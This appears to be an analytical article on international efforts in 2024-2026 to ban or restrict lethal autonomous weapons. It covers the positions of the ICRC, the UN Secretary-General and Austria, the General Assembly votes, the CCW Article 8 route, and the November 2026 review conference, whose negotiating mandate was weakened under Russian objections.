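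At the UN briefing on the second appeal, a journalist asked about three civilians allegedly killed in Ukraine by an AI-guided weapon. Neither the UN nor the ICRC speaker could comment on the case. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target people, according to UN Geneva's summary.

### How much does Guterres want to ban?

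The Associated Press report carried by ABC News noted that the 2026 appeal "stops short of calling for a blanket ban". In an advocacy paper the same month, the ICRC likewise wrote that it was not seeking a total ban and wanted to keep only the least acceptable kinds out of use.

Guterres often sounds as if he wants a broader ban than the ICRC does. In the conclusions to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), he calls machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives" morally repugnant and says international law should ban them. Read literally, that ban might cover a ship's defence system that shoots down a crewed aircraft. The ICRC would allow such a system, within limits.

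In the next paragraph, however, Guterres asks for a two-tier treaty. It would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all the others. This is close to the ICRC's proposal but less exact. He doesn't say whether the ban would cover weapons that meet either condition or only those that meet both. He calls the targeting of humans a line that states must not cross, but doesn't list it as a separate prohibition in the proposed treaty.

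At the August 2026 briefing, Gisel told journalists that the appeal sought to prohibit certain weapons and restrict others. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads UNODA's Geneva branch, repeated the Secretary-General's broader language. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* quotes her as saying that machines that take lives "without human control and judgement" should be prohibited. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since Guterres has signed two appeals for prohibitions and restrictions. Still, his stronger phrases make it easier for critics to portray the joint effort as a campaign against all autonomous weapons.

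### What UNODA does

UNODA supports the diplomatic meetings and collects governments' views, whatever their position. In December 2023 the General Assembly asked Guterres for a report on autonomous weapons. On 1 February 2024 UNODA wrote to all member and observer states asking for their views, and also invited submissions from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. It reproduced the replies that arrived by 25 May and promised to post later ones on its website.

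The finished report is 179 pages long. Austria, Russia, Israel, India and the United States replied. The annexes include the ICRC's submission and 28 from civil society, including one from Stop Killer Robots. The main summary covers only the views of states, but it includes the ICRC's ideas because governments had adopted them. Some states used the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the proposed measures include restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

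The summary reports that several states wanted a treaty, while several others thought existing law was enough. It also lists possible benefits of autonomous weapons, such as greater precision and better protection of civilians. "Many" states wanted to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control, but only "several" wanted to ban those designed to target humans directly. The United Nations doesn't say how many states these words represent, so they are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people had less support.

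Guterres gives his own opinion in a separate final section, where he repeats his call for a treaty by 2026. UNODA, as part of his secretariat, has to convey that opinion while serving governments that disagree with it. At the 2026 briefing, Régimbal argued for starting negotiations but stressed that the decision belonged to states.

The Secretary-General has a more formal duty as the CCW's depositary, the official who handles its paperwork. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains in a briefing for governments that if a state proposes in writing to negotiate a new protocol, he must ask all the parties for their views. A conference follows if at least 65 of them, a majority, agree. His own support for a treaty does not affect this procedure.

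### New York, May 2025

In his 2024 report, Guterres also suggested informal consultations. The General Assembly agreed, and they took place in New York in May 2025. According to Blanchard and Goussac, the aim was to brief diplomats there on the GGE's work and to discuss matters the group had not examined in detail. The Assembly's resolution required the consultations to support the GGE, which helped reassure states that regarded the CCW as the only proper forum.

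Spoljaric addressed the meeting on its first day, 12 May. She called the rolling text "a sound basis for negotiations" in *Preserving human control over the use of force* (Spoljaric, 2025). She also asked what would happen if armed groups obtained autonomous weapons or police forces used them, subjects that the Geneva talks, with their focus on IHL, had largely left aside. She said that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context".

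She urged the delegates to consider how to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings", without asking them to choose the CCW. Fifteen months later, she and Guterres named the CCW conference as the clearest path, though they didn't say it was the only one.

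## Austria, the 2024 Vienna conference and the choice of where to negotiate

On 29 and 30 April 2024, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads". Over 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria described it as the largest global gathering on autonomous weapons so far. It followed five preparatory regional conferences. At one of them, in Costa Rica in February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a treaty, which the ICRC took as a sign of momentum.

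Participants discussed autonomous weapons at the 2024 Vienna conference but did not negotiate. Austria, as chair, summarized the discussion in its own name, so no state could veto the summary or had to act on it.

ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric sat on the conference's high-level panel with Austrian foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg. On the weekend before the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the Dutch peace organization PAX and the Austrian Red Cross held a civil society forum. The Austrian Red Cross is a National Society, separate from the ICRC, so its role in the forum did not commit the ICRC to the campaign's positions.

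Spoljaric asked governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026, with the two bans and the restrictions that the ICRC had proposed in 2021. In her speech (ICRC, 2024), she also mentioned allegations that armies were already using autonomous weapons. She said these were hard to verify but pointed to "disturbing trends". In its summary as chair, Austria called the targeting of people a pressing ethical issue but did not ask for a ban.

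Governments and Red Cross organizations met again in October 2024 at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where participants made a pledge on autonomous weapons. Such pledges are voluntary and commit only those who sign them.

### How closely Austria agrees with the ICRC

Austria's UN submission supports banning autonomous weapons that select and engage people, but only if they do so "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person" and offends the principles of humanity or public conscience. The ICRC's proposed ban has no such condition.

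The two bans are the same for anyone who thinks that killing by a machine process always violates human dignity. But a government that saw no such violation in a machine firing at soldiers on a front line could accept Austria's wording and keep its weapons. Austria may have chosen the wording partly so that states opposed to an outright ban could accept it.

On other points Austria is closer to the campaign. It uses the campaign's standard of meaningful human control and expects the operator to assess an attack morally as well as legally. It also wants a treaty to reflect human rights law and international criminal law, because it thinks people are very likely to use autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. Its limits on time, area, number of strikes and types of target resemble the ICRC's, but the submission does not ask for the ICRC's rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects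 that are military objectives by nature.

Other supporters of regulation differ more widely. Palestine has proposed banning weapons that target people. France and Germany have proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. An anti-personnel weapon could remain legal under their proposal if a commander set its limits and answered for its use.

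### Three resolutions in New York

Austria also worked through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023, it and 43 co-sponsors introduced the resolution that asked Secretary-General António Guterres for his report on autonomous weapons. A second resolution, in 2024, led to the New York consultations of May 2025, and states adopted a third in 2025.

The First Committee votes on each text before the full Assembly does. In the committee, 164 states supported the 2023 resolution, 161 the second and 156 the third, according to the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots. In the full Assembly, the three resolutions received 152, 166 and 164 votes. Attendance varies, so these small changes mean little. The United States' shift from voting for the first resolution to voting against the third is more important.

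These majorities overstate support for a treaty. A government that opposes negotiations can still vote for a report or a round of consultations, as the United States did in 2023. When the CCW's review conference had to decide whether to negotiate in November 2026, nearly 100 countries spoke in favour, according to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces. That is still a clear majority, but about 60 fewer than had voted for the resolutions.

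### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty mostly argue that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with that law, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia likewise sees no convincing case for new prohibitions.

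This argument has some merit. IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so an army that launched a munition without knowing what it would hit could already be breaking the law. A government that ignored the existing rules might also ignore the new ones.

The ICRC accepts that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Spoljaric told the Vienna conference that they do not exist in a "lawless space". But she also said that IHL "is not static" and that states had adopted seven new IHL treaties in three decades. In its June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC wrote that existing law "does not provide all the answers" and that new rules would give weapons developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns.

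The seven treaties show that states have been willing to add to IHL, but not that autonomous weapons require another addition. A better argument for adding to it is that lawyers disagree about how the existing rules apply, such as when an attack begins. Two armies could both claim to follow IHL while allowing their weapons very different degrees of autonomy. National controls would not settle such differences, because each government would apply its own interpretation.

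The ICRC is less convincing when it presents new rules as clarifications of existing law. Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature goes beyond that law, so the ICRC has to defend the limit as a change. Governments can understand the existing law and still reasonably object.

### Geneva or somewhere else

The CCW's members include Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel. A protocol agreed there would have the consent of the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons, but any one of them can block it. Supporters could outvote them in the General Assembly, or at a separate conference like the one that produced the landmine ban. The major military powers would then probably not join the treaty.

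Spoljaric said in her Vienna speech that recent IHL treaties had influenced government policies and the defence industry around the world, even though not all states had ratified them. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same effect, it could be worthwhile without Russia's signature. But that influence would be slower and less certain than a legal duty, and armies that expect to fight Russia might be reluctant to accept limits that Russia had refused.

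In 2024 Stop Killer Robots thought the CCW could not deliver a treaty and wanted the General Assembly to authorize negotiations. Late that year it described progress in the CCW as "a tall order", since members could not agree on rules of procedure. After the 2025 resolution, it urged states to use the review conference to commit to negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so". By August 2026, in its briefing for governments, the campaign considered the choice of forum "less important than starting the process itself" and wanted a mandate limited to one year.

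The ICRC started without a preference for where states should negotiate. In July 2022 it asked for "immediate, concrete steps at the international level", and in a later statement it was "confident that states will find a way to start negotiations". In May 2025 Spoljaric still mentioned several possible settings. The ICRC did not specifically ask states to use the CCW review conference to launch negotiations on a protocol until June 2026, and the joint appeal with Guterres followed in August. By November the ICRC wanted the CCW to negotiate in 2027.

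A practical reason to focus on the CCW was that the mandate of its expert group, the GGE, was running out, so the conference had to decide what came next. The CCW probably also suited the ICRC because it brings together opposing armies that the ICRC has to keep talking to. Neither the campaign nor the ICRC was committed to the CCW on principle, but the ICRC's appeals in 2026 depended much more on the CCW's success than the campaign's did.

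### The Article 8 route

In its August briefing, the campaign described a way around a veto, which is to make a written proposal for a new protocol under Article 8 of the CCW. The proposal needs the agreement of 65 of the 128 parties, and the campaign counted 66 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

If two of the 66 states changed their minds and no others replaced them, the proposal would fail. The 66 had said only that they were ready to negotiate from a particular text, and some might not agree in writing to a conference that Russia and the United States opposed. A state that wanted to avoid the quarrel could choose not to reply, which would have the same effect as refusing.

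Article 8 is less clear about how a conference would adopt the protocol. It requires adoption "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents could argue that the protocol also requires consensus. Supporters could reply that the article does not mention consensus and that a new conference may write its own rules. All states could take part, including those outside the CCW, so the first serious dispute would probably be about voting.

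Opponents might also question whether Article 8 applies. The article allows new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons" that existing protocols don't cover. Since engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, a government could claim that autonomous weapons are not a category. This objection is weaker, because the parties have discussed autonomous weapons as a separate subject since 2014.

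Any protocol that a conference adopted would bind only the states that accepted it, and would enter into force six months after 20 states had done so. Article 8 prevents a single state from blocking the start of negotiations, though one might still be able to block the adoption of a protocol.

### A week in November

On 22 October 2026, 50 states asked the review conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their plan, led by Ireland, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report lists France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico among the 50. The United Kingdom did not join them.

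The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. The day before, Magnus Løvold of the newsletter Spoiler Alert reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) that diplomats expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observer organizations speak. Russia blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued in informal sessions. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report relayed in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

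Most states wanted much more. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, while a dozen states supported a one-year deadline instead. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one year, according to another summary of Guardian reporting, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

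*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way. By Thursday evening the draft contained bracketed alternatives, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain. During the night this became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning delegates had a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

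That text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. An hour later, on Saturday 21 November, delegates announced a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under IHL, with the GGE reporting back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, but it doesn't rule one out. Its reference to IHL leaves out human rights law, which Austria had wanted a treaty to include.

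Russia's refusal decided the final wording, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, although the Guardian had counted both among the 50 states behind the October plan. Without Russia, supporters might have kept the word "negotiate", but they would still have had to persuade the United States to accept a treaty.

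Austria, Ireland, Brazil and Belgium softened their positions in the last hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing, which was a reasonable fear because the GGE's mandate was ending. But they accepted a process in which any party can block a treaty again in 2028, and the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until then before trying Article 8.

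The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" and described it as a mandate to begin drafting. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that delay put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying the technology. Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW.

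Austria has not said which route it will take. Its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing, said Austria had fought for a stronger mandate and promised to continue, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026). On 30 November all parties on the Austrian parliament's foreign affairs committee voted to support a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). The word "ban" is again broader than Austria's policy, since Austria asked the UN for a two-tier treaty.
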